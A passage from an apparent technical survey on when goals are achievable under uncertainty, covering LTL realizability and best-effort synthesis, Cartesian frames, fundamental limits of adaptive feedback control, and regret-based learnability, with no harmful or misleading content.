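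The goal $\varphi$ is a formula in linear temporal logic (LTL), which describes whole histories rather than single states. The formula $\bigcirc p$ means that $p$ holds at the next step, $\Diamond p$ means that $p$ holds now or at some later step, and $\Box p$ means that $p$ holds now and at every later step. For example, $\Box(\text{request} \rightarrow \Diamond\,\text{grant})$ means that every request is eventually granted. A variant, LTLf, describes finite histories, which suits tasks that end.

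A goal is *satisfiable* if some history meets it, in other words if some agent strategy and some environment strategy together produce such a history. It is *realizable* if one agent strategy meets it against every environment strategy:

$$\exists\sigma\;\exists\gamma:\; \mathrm{Play}(\sigma,\gamma) \models \varphi \qquad \text{(satisfiable)}$$

$$\exists\sigma\;\forall\gamma:\; \mathrm{Play}(\sigma,\gamma) \models \varphi \qquad \text{(realizable)}$$

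A strategy that meets the goal against every environment strategy is a *winning strategy*. *Incremental LTLf Synthesis* (2026) uses "realizable" in the same sense for tasks that end.

A very short goal can separate the two notions. Aminof, De Giacomo and Rubin, in *Reactive Synthesis of Dominant Strategies*, encode the game of matching pennies, in which the agent shows one side of a coin and wins if the environment then shows the same side. Let $y$ mean that the agent shows heads and $x$ that the environment does. The goal takes two lines:

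$$y \rightarrow \bigcirc x$$
$$\neg y \rightarrow \bigcirc \neg x$$

The matching goal is satisfiable, because the agent can show heads and the environment can follow with heads, but it is not realizable, because the environment can always answer with the opposite side. Realizability here depends on the order of moves. *First-Order LTLf Synthesis with Lookback (Extended Version)* (2025) gives $\Box(x = y)$, where $x$ and $y$ are numbers, as an example of a realizable goal. There the agent picks $y$ after seeing $x$, so it only has to copy $x$.

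A satisfiable goal may be achievable in just one environment, so satisfiability is weaker than possibility ($\forall\gamma\,\exists\sigma$). In these games, possibility is equivalent to realizability. If no agent strategy wins against every environment strategy, a theorem by the logician Donald Martin implies that one environment strategy defeats every agent strategy. In matching pennies, that strategy always shows the opposite side. The treasure and monster example gave a different result because neither environment reacted to the agent, and the agent couldn't see which one it was in. Here the agent sees every move, and the environment class includes an opponent that reacts in the worst way for the agent.

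### The cost of finding a winning strategy

Amir Pnueli and Roni Rosner proved in 1989 that LTL synthesis is 2EXPTIME-complete. 2EXPTIME is the class of problems solvable in at most $2^{2^{p(n)}}$ steps, where $n$ is the length of the input and $p$ is some polynomial. Because LTL synthesis is complete for this class, no algorithm can reduce the worst case to a single exponential. If $p(n) = n$, the bound for a formula of ten symbols has 309 digits. LTLf synthesis is also 2EXPTIME-complete.

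Most of the computation goes into converting the formula into an automaton, a machine with finitely many states that reads the history and tracks what the goal still requires. The automaton can have doubly exponentially many states, though *Best-Effort Synthesis* notes that a key step of the conversion often takes much less computation in practice. The automaton's states then become the positions of the game. For a task that ends, the algorithm works backwards from the states in which the agent has met the goal.

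This is the least-fixed-point construction that failed on the tree. It works here because the board is finite, so an agent that can win at all can win within a fixed number of moves. To handle the tree, the designer can add an *environment assumption*, a formula $E$ that limits the environment strategies the agent has to beat to those that guarantee $E$. A suitable assumption is that a tree that the agent chops again and again eventually falls:

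$$\Box\Diamond\,\text{chop} \rightarrow \Diamond\,\text{down}$$

Under this assumption, "keep chopping until the tree is down" is a winning strategy, even though nothing limits the number of chops.

### Between satisfiable and realizable

Planners call a winning strategy a *strong solution*. *LTLf Best-Effort Synthesis in Nondeterministic Planning Domains* (De Giacomo, Parretti and Zhu, 2023) defines the other extreme, a *cooperative solution*, as a strategy that achieves the goal against at least one environment strategy. Buying a lottery ticket meets this very low standard for the goal of becoming rich, because the ticket could win.

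A *strong cyclic solution* lies between these two. It may not reach the goal for a while, but it can still reach it from every state it can lead to. Suppose a robot has to pick up a block and its gripper may slip on any attempt. There is no strong solution, since the gripper may slip every time. But "try until the block is in the gripper" is a strong cyclic solution, because the robot can try again after each slip. *Beyond Strong-Cyclic* (Aminof, De Giacomo and colleagues, 2022) describes such policies as a formal version of trial and error. If the outcomes are random, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and action, these policies reach the goal with probability 1.

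Whether a strong cyclic solution is good enough therefore depends on why the environment is unpredictable. It is good enough if the gripper slips at random, but not if a person knocks the block away every time.

### Best-effort strategies

A traditional synthesis algorithm returns nothing when the goal is unrealizable. Aminof, De Giacomo and Rubin wanted it to return a strategy that at least never throws away a chance of success. To define this, let $S(\sigma)$ be the set of environment strategies, among those that the assumption allows, against which $\sigma$ achieves the goal. Then $\sigma_1$ *dominates* $\sigma_2$ if it succeeds wherever $\sigma_2$ does:

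$$S(\sigma_2) \subseteq S(\sigma_1)$$

The dominance is strict if $\sigma_1$ also succeeds against some environment strategy that defeats $\sigma_2$. A strategy is *best-effort* if no other strategy strictly dominates it. The definition does not use probabilities or degrees of success.

If a winning strategy exists, the best-effort strategies are exactly the winning ones, because a winning strategy strictly dominates every strategy that sometimes fails. It's less obvious that a best-effort strategy exists when there is no winning one, because one could imagine an endless series of strategies, each strictly better than the last.

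The proof that this does not happen uses the value of a history. A history is *winning* if the agent has a strategy that is sure to achieve the goal from there, *losing* if the goal is out of reach whatever the agent and the environment do, and *pending* in all other cases. A strategy also has a value at each history, depending on whether it always, sometimes or never succeeds from there. A strategy is best-effort if and only if, at every history it can lead to, its value is the highest any strategy could have there. So it must guarantee success from winning histories and keep success possible in pending ones, but it may do anything in losing ones.

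De Giacomo and colleagues use this condition to construct a best-effort strategy. They start with any strategy and look for a history at which it falls short of the best value. From that history onwards, they replace the strategy with one that attains the value, then repeat this for other histories. The limit of the resulting sequence meets the condition everywhere.

Their algorithm is more direct. It builds one board from the planning problem and the automaton for the goal, and solves two games on it. In the first, the environment does its worst, and the solution gives the states from which the agent can force a win, with a move for each. In the second, the environment helps, and the solution gives the states from which the two together can reach the goal, again with moves. The algorithm then combines the two solutions:

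- in a state from which the agent can force a win, make the move from the first game;
- in any other state from which the goal is still reachable, make the move from the second game;
- in the remaining states, make any legal move.

*Best-Effort Synthesis* handles general environment assumptions in a similar way, with a larger board that also records whether the assumption still holds. Solving a second or third game on the same board adds little to the time needed to build it, so best-effort synthesis is 2EXPTIME-complete too. The best upper bound obtainable from earlier work was four stacked exponentials. The problem cannot be easier than ordinary synthesis, because a best-effort strategy is a winning strategy whenever a winning strategy exists.

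### Building an arch with an unreliable partner

De Giacomo and colleagues illustrate the method with a robot that must build an arch out of blocks in a workspace it shares with a person. After each of the robot's actions, the person may move blocks too. The robot has no strong solution, because the person can always take the arch apart. The history is still pending, because the person might leave the arch alone or even help.

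They describe one run of a best-effort strategy. All the blocks start in storage.

| Robot | Person |
|---|---|
| Places the first block | Does nothing |
| Places a second block | Adds a third |
| Does nothing | Puts the second block back in storage |
| Places the second block again | Adds a fourth |
| Places the top block | Does nothing, so the arch stands |

The strategy can handle a partner that alternates between helping and hindering, because it chooses each move from the current state of the board. In tests on a laptop with a 20-minute limit, the algorithm solved problems with one object and up to 1,000 locations, while the earlier method, applied directly, handled only six locations. With six objects, the new algorithm handled only ten locations. Extra objects make the goal formula longer, and the computation needed can grow doubly exponentially with the length of this formula but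 only exponentially with the size of the planning domain. Finding a best-effort strategy took 10 to 15% longer than finding a cooperative one.

In the third row of the table, the robot does nothing, which is odd for a strategy called "best-effort". The definition allows this because the arch was still possible afterwards. If the person can build the whole arch alone, even a robot that never moves is following a best-effort strategy. Its history is always pending, since the person might yet build the arch, and no other strategy could make it winning. A more active robot doesn't strictly dominate the idle one, because the environment strategies include a person who builds the arch only if the robot keeps still.

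### What "best" leaves open

In matching pennies, every agent strategy is best-effort. Showing heads succeeds against an environment that always shows heads, and showing tails succeeds against one that always shows tails, so neither dominates the other. Aminof and colleagues call the choice between two such strategies "a gamble", because each succeeds in some environments where the other fails.

The odds in such a gamble may be very poor. For the passer-by with one attempt at the safe, dialing any of the million numbers is a best-effort strategy, because each number works in an environment where all the others fail. Since every task has a best-effort strategy, the existence of one does not make a task feasible. Classifying the task as winning, pending or losing at the start is more informative, but "pending" covers everything from near certainty to one chance in a million.

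Adding probabilities doesn't remove this limitation. Several stochastic environments can allow the same transitions with different probabilities. *Beyond Strong-Cyclic* shows that a finite-memory policy that is best-effort for one such environment is best-effort for all of them. This is useful to a designer who knows what can happen but not how often, a setting that Aminof, De Giacomo and colleagues also study in *Stochastic Best-Effort Strategies for Borel Goals*. But the designer can't infer a policy's chance of success from its being best-effort, because that chance can differ greatly between those environments.

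A *dominant* strategy meets a stronger condition and avoids the gamble. It dominates all other strategies, so it succeeds against every environment strategy that at least one agent strategy can beat. Matching pennies has no dominant strategy. Deciding whether a goal has one is again 2EXPTIME-complete.

Aminof and colleagues describe a robotic vacuum cleaner that cleans one of two rooms at each step. Its goal is to clean each room in the same step that dirt falls there. It has no winning strategy, because dirt may fall in both rooms at once. They claim that it is dominant to clean room A if dirt has just fallen there and room B otherwise. This is true if the dirt falls regardless of what the robot does, but their definition also covers environments that react. Suppose no dirt falls at first. If the robot cleans room B, both rooms then get dirty, but if it cleans room A, both stay clean forever.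 Their strategy cleans room B and fails, whereas cleaning room A would have succeeded. The claim holds if dirt falls in at least one room at every step, because at most one move then keeps the goal within reach.

Whether a strategy is best-effort depends on which environment strategies are considered, so a strategy can stop being best-effort when the assumption about the environment becomes more precise. In matching pennies, showing tails is best-effort, but not once the agent knows that the environment always shows heads. Winning and dominant strategies, by contrast, keep their status when the agent learns more about its environment.

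How the assumption is expressed also matters. For winning strategies, synthesis is equally hard whether the agent has to achieve $\varphi$ in environments that guarantee $E$ or achieve $E \rightarrow \varphi$ in all environments. For best-effort strategies, the second formulation can allow bad strategies. *Best-Effort Synthesis* gives the example of the *Star Wars* droid C-3PO, who loads boxes at a space port where the guards will dismantle him if he ever stops while boxes are waiting. His goal is to survive until someone rescues him. If boxes are waiting and the guards obey the rules, loading nothing at the first step is certain to fail. Yet it can be part of a best-effort strategy for $E \rightarrow \varphi$, because it does well against guards who break the rules by dismantling only droids that work, and success against them counts even though the assumption was meant to exclude them.

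### Several goals at once

A designer often wants an agent to achieve several goals but would settle for some of them. De Giacomo, Parretti and Zhu (2025), in *LTLf Adaptive Synthesis for Multi-Tier Goals in Nondeterministic Domains*, rank goals in tiers, each more demanding than the one before. An *adaptive* strategy always guarantees the highest tier it can and, without giving up that guarantee, keeps the highest possible further tier achievable in case the environment reacts favourably. If the environment's reactions make it possible to guarantee a higher tier, the strategy guarantees that one too.

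Their example is a cleaning robot in a circular building. It must clean Office D, should preferably also clean Lab II, and ideally would clean the lab first. The lab is behind gates that the building manager may close at any time. At the start, the robot can guarantee only that it will clean Office D, and only by going through the other offices, because the manager could lock it in if it went through the gates. It therefore has to give up cleaning the lab first. After cleaning Office D, it goes on to the lab if the gates are open.

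A best-effort strategy for a single tier may do worse than an adaptive one. A strategy for the first tier could stop after cleaning the office, and one for the second could go to the lab first and get stuck there. Adaptive strategies always exist, and the computation needed to find one grows only with the square of the number of tiers.

The goals may also have no natural ranking. *Optimal LTLf Synthesis* (Cao, Schewe and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot that should visit as many of five rooms as possible. One path leads to Room 1 for certain. On the other path, the environment decides whether the robot can visit Rooms 2 and 3 or Rooms 4 and 5. If the designer has to promise particular rooms in advance, the first path is better, because it guarantees Room 1 and the second path doesn't guarantee any particular room. If only the number of rooms matters, the second path is better, because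 it guarantees two.

The two standards again differ in the order of the quantifiers. The first, *max-guarantee*, requires one set of goals that the strategy achieves in every environment, while the second, *max-observation*, allows a different set for each environment. Both problems are 2EXPTIME-complete, like ordinary synthesis. Cao and colleagues also define an incremental version of max-observation, which maximizes what the agent can still ensure after every history. Suppose the robot has reached Room 2 and can go on to either Room 3 or both Rooms 4 and 5. Both choices meet the original guarantee of two rooms, but the incremental version requires the robot to go to Rooms 4 and 5, which brings the total to three.

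### Ensurable outcomes

The same idea of a guarantee appears in agent foundations, without formulas or turns. Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild (2021), in *Cartesian Frames*, describe a decision by a set $A$ of options for the agent, a set $E$ of states of the environment, and a function that assigns an outcome $a \cdot e$ to each pair. One can write such a *Cartesian frame* as a table, with a row for each option and a column for each state. A set $S$ of outcomes is *ensurable* if at least one row lies entirely inside it:

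$$\exists a \in A\;\; \forall e \in E:\; a \cdot e \in S$$

In their example, a driver chooses a road without knowing what the weather will be. At first she knows only the seaside road and the highway, and later she discovers a country road.

| Road | Rain | Cloud | Sun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seaside | late, no view | on time, no view | on time, good view |
| Highway | on time, no view | on time, no view | on time, no view |
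| Country | on time, good view | on time, good view | on time, good view |

With the first two roads, she can ensure that she arrives on time by taking the highway, but she can't ensure both that and a good view. The country road lets her ensure both. Before she discovers it, the seaside road is the best-effort choice for arriving on time with a good view, because it sometimes achieves both and the highway never does. But the seaside road makes her late if it rains. An agent that does its best for an ambitious goal can therefore miss a modest one that it could have ensured, and tiered goals address this problem.

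Suppose the rows are the agent's whole strategies, the columns are the environment's strategies, and the outcomes are histories. Then a goal is realizable exactly when the set of histories that meet it is ensurable. In this theory, the driver can observe the weather when her rows are closed under conditional policies such as "take the seaside road if it is sunny and the highway otherwise". This is essentially the definition of knowledge in terms of what an agent could do.

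Frames also make it possible to compare agents. Garrabrant and colleagues define a *morphism* from one frame to another as a pair of functions. One function, $g$, sends each option of the first agent to an option of the second, and the other, $h$, sends each state of the second environment to a state of the first. They must satisfy

$$a \cdot h(f) = g(a) \star f$$

for every option $a$ of the first agent and every state $f$ of the second environment, where $\star$ gives the outcomes in the second frame. If $a$ ensures $S$ in the first frame, the left side is always in $S$, so $g(a)$ ensures $S$ in the second. The second agent can therefore ensure everything that the first can. There is a morphism from the driver's original frame to the one with the country road, because discovering a road takes nothing away from her.

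The theory can also treat several agents as one. Neither of the two people with red and blue buttons can ensure a match alone. If the pair counts as a single agent, "both press red" becomes a row in the table, and the pair can ensure a match by choosing it. But this assumes that the two people can choose a row together, which they could not do. The theory assumes from the start that an agent can freely choose any of its options, so whoever writes down the table has already decided what the agent can do.

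## How much ignorance of the environment's dynamics can feedback overcome?

A synthesis algorithm starts from a description of everything the environment might do. The controller of a machine or a chemical process often starts with much less information, because nobody knows exactly how the process responds, and it has to learn this while keeping the process under control. For some simple systems, control theorists have worked out exactly how ignorant of the dynamics a controller can be before no policy is guaranteed to succeed.

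The basic system has a single number $x_t$ as its state, for example the deviation of a temperature from its target:

$$x_{t+1} = f(x_t) + u_t + w_{t+1}$$

Here $u_t$ is the control (the agent's action), $f$ describes the dynamics, and $w_{t+1}$ is noise, which can be any bounded sequence. The goal is to keep the state bounded forever. A controller that knows $f$ can set $u_t = -f(x_t)$, so the next state is just the noise. The task is therefore possible for every $f$. A controller that does not know $f$ needs one policy, or *feedback law*, that works for a whole class of functions.

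In *How much Uncertainty can be Dealt with by Feedback?*, Xie and Guo (2000) allow any feedback law of the form $u_t = \pi_t(x_0, \dots, x_t)$. Each $\pi_t$ can be arbitrary, so there is no limit on memory or computing time, and the law need not be computable. If no such law works for a class of functions, the reason is that the controller does not know which function it faces.

### The largest slope

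Xie and Guo measure the controller's ignorance by how steep $f$ might be. They define the generalized slope of a function as

$$\|f\| = \lim_{\alpha \to \infty}\; \sup_{x, y}\; \frac{|f(x) - f(y)|}{|x - y| + \alpha}$$

The $\alpha$ in the denominator cancels the effect of bounded jumps and wiggles, so only steepness over long distances counts. Any bounded function has slope 0, $2x + 100 \sin x$ has slope 2, and $x^2$ has infinite slope. If $\|f\| < L$, there is a constant $c$ such that $|f(x) - f(y)| \le L|x - y| + c$ for all $x$ and $y$.

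Their theorem concerns the class of functions with slope at most $L$. If $L < \tfrac{3}{2} + \sqrt{2} \approx 2.914$, a single feedback law keeps the state bounded for every function in the class, every starting state and every bounded noise sequence. If $L$ is at least this number, then for every law and every starting state, some function in the class makes the state unbounded. *Feedback Capacity over Networks* (2017), which extends the problem to networks of such systems, calls this number the Xie–Guo constant.

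The negative half of the theorem is a worst-case result. The function that defeats a law depends on the law, and another law may control it easily. So a slope of 3 rules out a guarantee for the whole class, but it doesn't mean a typical system with slope 3 would escape control. Xie and Guo point out that most practical systems are not complete black boxes, and extra knowledge makes the class smaller.

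### The nearest-neighbour law

The law that achieves the positive half is simple. After each step, the controller subtracts its own control from the new state, which gives a noisy reading of $f$ at the old state:

$$z_i = x_{i+1} - u_i = f(x_i) + w_{i+1}$$

To estimate $f(x_t)$, it takes the reading from the earlier state closest to $x_t$, which has some index $i_t$. It cancels this estimate and aims for the midpoint of the range visited so far:

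$$u_t = -z_{i_t} + \tfrac{1}{2}(m_t + M_t)$$

where $m_t$ and $M_t$ are the smallest and largest states up to time $t$. (The full version switches to following a target signal whenever an earlier state is close enough.) Aiming for the midpoint is cautious. The next estimate will be accurate only if the next state is near an earlier one, and the middle of the range is the safest place to look for neighbours.

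Yao (2026), in *Universal Stabilization with Six Records*, derives a bound on the error. Let $d_t$ be the distance from $x_t$ to the nearest earlier state, and $W$ the bound on the noise. The estimate is wrong by at most $L d_t + c + W$, and noise in the next step adds at most $W$, so the next state lies within $L d_t + c + 2W$ of the midpoint. The controller doesn't need to know $L$, $c$ or $W$ to follow the law.

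In two examples, $f$ is a straight line, but the controller does not know this. In both examples there is no noise, the state starts at 0, and the first control is 0.

| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $f(x) = 2x + 1$ | 0 | 1 | 2.5 | 4.25 | 5.63 | 5.56 | 2.69 |
| $f(x) = 3x + 1$ | 0 | 1 | 3.5 | 9.25 | 21.9 | 48.8 | 105.2 |

With slope 2, the state moves outwards for four steps, then falls back among states the controller already has readings for. With slope 3, every new state is so far beyond the last that the nearest reading helps little, and the state eventually doubles at each step.

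### Why errors outrun learning

The threshold comes from the case in which every new state extends the visited range. The nearest earlier state is then the old end of the range, so $d_t = B_t - B_{t-1}$, where $B_t$ is the width of the range. If the constants are ignored, the next state can be as far as $L(B_t - B_{t-1})$ from the midpoint, which gives

$$B_{t+1} = \tfrac{1}{2}B_t + L(B_t - B_{t-1}) = \left(L + \tfrac{1}{2}\right)B_t - L\,B_{t-1}$$

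The solutions are built from powers of the roots of $\lambda^2 - (L + \tfrac{1}{2})\lambda + L = 0$. For slopes above 1, these roots are real exactly when $L \ge \tfrac{3}{2} + \sqrt{2}$. Both are then greater than 1, so the range of visited states, $B_t$, grows exponentially. Below the threshold the roots are complex, so the solution oscillates and $B_t$ would eventually have to shrink. The range of visited states cannot shrink, so the run of ever more distant states has to end.

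This explains why the nearest-neighbour law fails above the threshold, but the theorem covers every law. For any given law, one can construct an $f$ that defeats it by choosing the values of $f$ as the state moves. Suppose $x_t$ lies outside the earlier range, at distance $d_t$ from its nearest end. The earlier readings allow $f(x_t)$ to be any value in an interval of width $2Ld_t$, and the controller learns which value it is only after the state has left $x_t$. Whatever control the law prescribes, the possible next states also fill an interval of this width, at least one end of which is $Ld_t$ or more from the midpoint of the range. Choosing the value of $f$ that leads there makes the range grow at least as fast as the equation requires. Joining the chosen points with straight lines completes the function, and its slope is never more than $L$.

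Below the threshold, the theorem guarantees only that the state stays within some finite bound, which may be too large for the control to be useful in practice. For $f(x) = 2.9x + 1$, with the same start as in the table, the state grows under the nearest-neighbour law for 52 steps, to about $9 \times 10^{11}$, before it turns back.

### Memory

The nearest-neighbour law stores every reading and searches through all of them at each step, which no bounded agent can do forever. Xie and Guo suggested dividing the line into small intervals and keeping one reading per interval. Yao shows that with intervals of fixed width, the number of readings this requires has no upper limit as $L$ approaches the threshold.

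Yao's own law stores at most six readings and five other numbers, does bounded computation per step, and still succeeds for every $L$ below the threshold. It deletes a reading when the readings on either side are within $2R_t$ of each other, where $R_t$ is the larger of $B_t/6$ and the largest amount by which the range has ever grown in one step. Seven readings can't survive, because the first and last would be more than $6R_t$ apart, and $6R_t$ is at least the width of the whole range. In a simulated voltage converter, the law kept between two and six readings, whereas the interval method at its finest resolution kept 171 to 190. A controller with very little memory can therefore do as well as one with unlimited memory at keeping the state bounded.

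Some memory is necessary, however, even for certain classes of linear systems. *Robust stabilization of discrete-time linear systems requires nonlinear dynamic feedback* (2026) proves that for some compact sets of linear systems, no law that depends only on the current state stabilizes every member, even though each member can be stabilized separately. A law that uses the history can stabilize them all, because the controller can work out from past responses how to act on the system it faces.

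### Knowing the form of the function

How much the controller can cope with depends on what it already knows about $f$. If it knows that $f$ is a straight line through the origin, standard adaptive control can handle any slope. Knowing a symmetry also helps. If the value of $f$ at $x$ reveals its value at $-x$, each reading gives two values of $f$, the controller can aim for 0, and the largest distance from 0 follows $B_{t+1} = L(B_t - B_{t-1})$. The roots of this equation are real only when $L$ is at least 4, so the limit on $L$ rises from 2.914 to 4.

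The number 4 also appears in an older problem, in which the controller knows the shape of the function but not its scale:

$$x_{t+1} = \theta\,|x_t|^b + u_t + w_{t+1}$$

The exponent $b$ is known, but the coefficient $\theta$ is not. Guo's *Exploring the Capability and Limits of the Feedback Mechanism* describes the result for Gaussian noise. If $b < 4$, a feedback law that estimates $\theta$ by least squares and cancels the estimated term keeps the system stable. If $b \ge 4$, the state has a positive probability of going to infinity faster than exponentially under every feedback law. Other researchers later found the same critical exponent for bounded noise.

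Noise is essential here. Without it, a single reading at a nonzero state reveals $\theta$ exactly, and the controller can cancel the term from then on, whatever the exponent. In the slope problem, by contrast, the state can escape with no noise at all. Noise of size $W$ leaves an error of about $W/|x_{t-1}|^b$ in the estimate of $\theta$ from the last reading, and the next step multiplies this error by $|x_t|^b$. If $\ell_t$ is the logarithm of $|x_t|$ and constants are ignored, the worst case is

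$$\ell_{t+1} = b\,(\ell_t - \ell_{t-1})$$

This is the equation from the symmetric case, applied to logarithms. If the first two logarithms are 1 and 2, the next three are 3, 3 and 0 for $b = 3$; 4, 8 and 16 for $b = 4$; and 5, 15 and 50 for $b = 5$. As the state grows, the estimate of $\theta$ becomes more accurate, but for $b \ge 4$ the nonlinearity amplifies the remaining error faster than the estimate improves.

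### More unknown coefficients

With several unknown coefficients, the limits become tighter. Liu (2026), in *A Polynomial Criterion for Adaptive Stabilization of Discrete-Time Stochastic Nonlinear Systems*, reviews the case of $m$ power terms with known exponents $b_1 > \dots > b_m$ and unknown coefficients. A stabilizing law exists if and only if

$$x^{m+1} - (x - 1)\sum_{i=1}^{m} b_i\, x^{m-i} > 0 \quad \text{for all } x \text{ between } 1 \text{ and } b_1$$

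For one term, this condition reduces to $b_1 < 4$. For a sum of a cubic and a quadratic term, the left side is $x^3 - 3x^2 + x + 2$, which is about $-0.09$ at $x = 1.8$, so no feedback law can stabilize that system, although a system with either term alone could be stabilized. Guo notes that with enough unknown coefficients, stabilization is impossible in general for any leading exponent above 1.

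The controller may also not know how strongly its own actions affect the system. If an unknown nonzero factor $g$ multiplies the control, the critical exponent for one term falls from 4 to 3. Liu proves a similar polynomial criterion for several terms, and gives a control law that works whenever the criterion holds. Under this law, the controller sends pulses of increasing size to learn how the system responds, then uses that knowledge to bring the state back down. The time between rounds of pulses grows, so the pulses add nothing to the long-run average squared state. That average falls to the variance of the noise, which is the lowest value any law can achieve.

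### An unknown exponent

The critical exponent of 4 assumes that the controller knows $b$. Liu (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Adaptive Stabilization with an Unknown Growth Exponent*, considers a controller that knows neither the coefficient nor the exponent and faces bounded noise. One reading can't separate the two. At $x = 10$, for example, $10x^2$ and $x^3$ are both 1,000, but at $x = 100$ they differ by a factor of ten. The controller therefore needs readings at two different magnitudes, and the older reading, from a smaller state, is less precise. The worst case becomes roughly

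$$\ell_{t+1} = b\,(\ell_t - \ell_{t-2})$$

If the logarithms grow by a constant factor $z$ at each step, then $z = b(1 - 1/z^2)$, so $b = z^3/(z^2 - 1)$. The smallest exponent for which this growth can continue is the minimum of this expression over $z > 1$, which is $3\sqrt{3}/2 \approx 2.598$, at $z = \sqrt{3}$. When the exponent is known, the same calculation gives $b = z^2/(z - 1)$, which has a minimum of 4 at $z = 2$.

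Liu proves that the exact limit on the nominal exponent is 2.598. Below this limit, a single feedback law stabilizes every system whose coefficient and exponent are close enough to the nominal values. At or above it, no single law stabilizes every system in a neighbourhood of those values, however small the neighbourhood.

What matters here is whether the possible exponents form a finite list or a continuous range, not the size of the uncertainty. A controller that knows the exponent is either 3 or 3.1 can stabilize the system for any bounded range of coefficients, because both values are below 4, which is still the limit for a finite list. If the exponent could lie anywhere between 3 and 3.1, no control law is sure to succeed. A sufficiently precise reading can permanently rule out one of two candidates, but a continuous range always contains other exponents close to the true one.

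### More dimensions

Most real systems have more than one state variable. *A Game-Theoretic Characterization of Feedback Capability for Fully Coupled Vector-Valued Nonparametric Systems* (Liu, 2026) studies the original slope problem for a state with $d$ coordinates, any of which can affect all the others. The argument about the width of the visited range no longer works, because points in a plane or in space have no natural order.

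Liu replaces it with a game. At each step the controller chooses a control $u$, an adversary chooses a response $r$, and the next state is $u + r$. The adversary wins if the states are unbounded and there is a finite constant $B$ such that all its responses satisfy

$$\|r_i - r_j\| \le L\,\|x_i - x_j\| + B$$

Martin's theorem, which also applies to the games of reactive synthesis, implies that for each $L$, one of the players has a winning strategy. The value of the game, $\Gamma_d$, is the slope at which the winner changes. Liu proves that a single feedback law stabilizes all functions with slope at most $L$ if and only if $L < \Gamma_d$.

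The limit is the same whether the controller faces the game's adversary, which reacts to it, or a real function $f$, which stays fixed. Once the control law is fixed, the whole play against it is determined, and a theorem about extending functions then gives one fixed function that produces the adversary's responses. In the worst case, an unknown fixed environment is therefore as bad for the controller as an opponent that reacts within the same limit on slope.

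In one dimension, $\Gamma_1$ is the Xie–Guo constant. In two, Liu proves that the value is at least 7/5, which a version of the nearest-neighbour law achieves. It is below 1.141 in 100 dimensions and below 1.01975 in 1,000. For large $d$ it is approximately

$$\Gamma_d \approx 1 + \frac{\log d}{2d}$$

No exact value is known for any particular dimension above one.

A slope of 1 is a natural baseline, because a system with a smaller slope stays bounded even if the controller does nothing. In 1,000 dimensions, feedback raises the slope a controller is guaranteed to handle by less than 2% over that baseline. On a line, a state can move away from earlier readings in only two directions, but in a space with many dimensions it can nearly always move in a new direction that takes it far from all of them.

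### An environment that keeps changing

In all these problems the dynamics stay the same, so old readings remain useful. Guo also describes a linear system whose slope switches at random between two known values, $a_1$ and $a_2$, without the controller seeing which one applies. If the probability of a switch at each step is $p$, feedback can keep the average squared state bounded if and only if

$$(a_1 - a_2)^2\, p(1 - p) < 1$$

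The first factor measures how different the two environments are, and the second how hard it is to predict which comes next. If the chance of a switch at each step is 50%, the slopes must differ by less than 2. If the chance is 1%, they can differ by up to about 10. The limit is the same at 99%, because an environment that switches at almost every step is as predictable as one that almost never switches.

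### Looking less often

Many physical processes run continuously, but a digital controller measures the state only every $h$ seconds and holds its control constant in between. Guo describes results for the system $\dot{x} = f(x) + u$, where the controller knows only that $|f(x)| \le L|x| + c$. A controller that knew $f$ could always choose a constant control that brings the state to 0 at the next measurement, however large $h$ is. Whether a controller that doesn't know $f$ can control the system depends on the product $Lh$, which reflects how much the state can grow between measurements.

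Some law stabilizes the whole class if $Lh < \log 4 \approx 1.386$, and none does if $Lh > 7.53$. *An impossibility theorem on sampled-data feedback of uncertain nonlinear systems* (Ren and Guo, 2005) lowered the second bound to about 4.757. When $L = 10$ per second, some law can therefore stabilize the whole class by measuring every 0.13 seconds, but none can by measuring every half second. These results don't settle whether any law can do so at intervals between about 0.14 and 0.48 seconds.

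*Further Results on Limitations of Sampled-Data Feedback* (Ren, Cheng and Guo, 2014) reports an earlier theorem about systems in which $f$ grows faster than linearly and random disturbances act continuously. Such a system can be impossible to stabilize with sampled measurements, even if the controller knows $f$ and measures very often, because the controller cannot respond to a disturbance until the next measurement.

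## What can an agent learn to do when some mistakes are irreversible?

A controller learning an unknown system can let the state drift far from its target and still bring it back later. Other mistakes are permanent, such as driving a rover off a cliff. Learning theorists use a standard that covers both cases, because it allows an agent to make mistakes while it learns if they have little effect on its long-run performance. By this standard, a goal is feasible over a class of environments if one policy does nearly as well in each environment as a policy designed for that environment alone.

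### Regret and learnable classes

Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, scores a policy $\pi$ in an environment $e$ by its expected discounted reward. Each reward $r_n$ lies between 0 and 1, and the discount factor $\gamma$, which is less than 1, gives later rewards less weight:

$$U_e(\pi, \gamma) = (1-\gamma)\; \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{n=0}^{\infty} \gamma^n r_n\right]$$

The factor $1-\gamma$ keeps the score between 0 and 1. An agent with discount factor $\gamma$ looks roughly $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps ahead. Its regret is the amount by which it falls short of the best policy for the true environment:

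$$\mathrm{Reg}_e(\pi, \gamma) = \max_{\pi'} U_e(\pi', \gamma) - U_e(\pi, \gamma)$$

Learning takes time, so regret is rarely zero. The important question is how it changes as the agent looks further ahead. Suppose the best policy earns 1 at every step, and the agent earns nothing for the ten steps it takes to learn that policy. Its regret is $1 - \gamma^{10}$, which is 0.096 for $\gamma = 0.99$, 0.010 for $\gamma = 0.999$ and 0.001 for $\gamma = 0.9999$. If instead its first mistake prevents it from ever earning anything, its regret is 1 for every $\gamma$.

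An environment class $\mathcal{M}$ is *learnable* if there are policies $\pi_\gamma$, one for each discount factor, whose regret vanishes in every environment of the class:

$$\lim_{\gamma \to 1} \mathrm{Reg}_e(\pi_\gamma, \gamma) = 0 \quad \text{for every } e \in \mathcal{M}$$

Kosoy uses this definition in *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. The policy may depend on how far ahead the agent looks, but not on which environment it is in, so the quantifiers have the same order as in uniform success. The definition replaces "succeeds" with "falls short by an amount that vanishes". A class with only one environment is always learnable, because the agent can follow the best policy for that environment.

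Many theorists instead add up undiscounted rewards over $T$ steps and require total regret to be *sublinear*, which means that it grows more slowly than $T$, so the average regret per step goes to 0. This requirement allows rates that differ greatly in practice. The average falls to 0.01 after 10,000 steps if total regret is $\sqrt{T}$, but only after $10^{200}$ steps if it is $T^{0.99}$.

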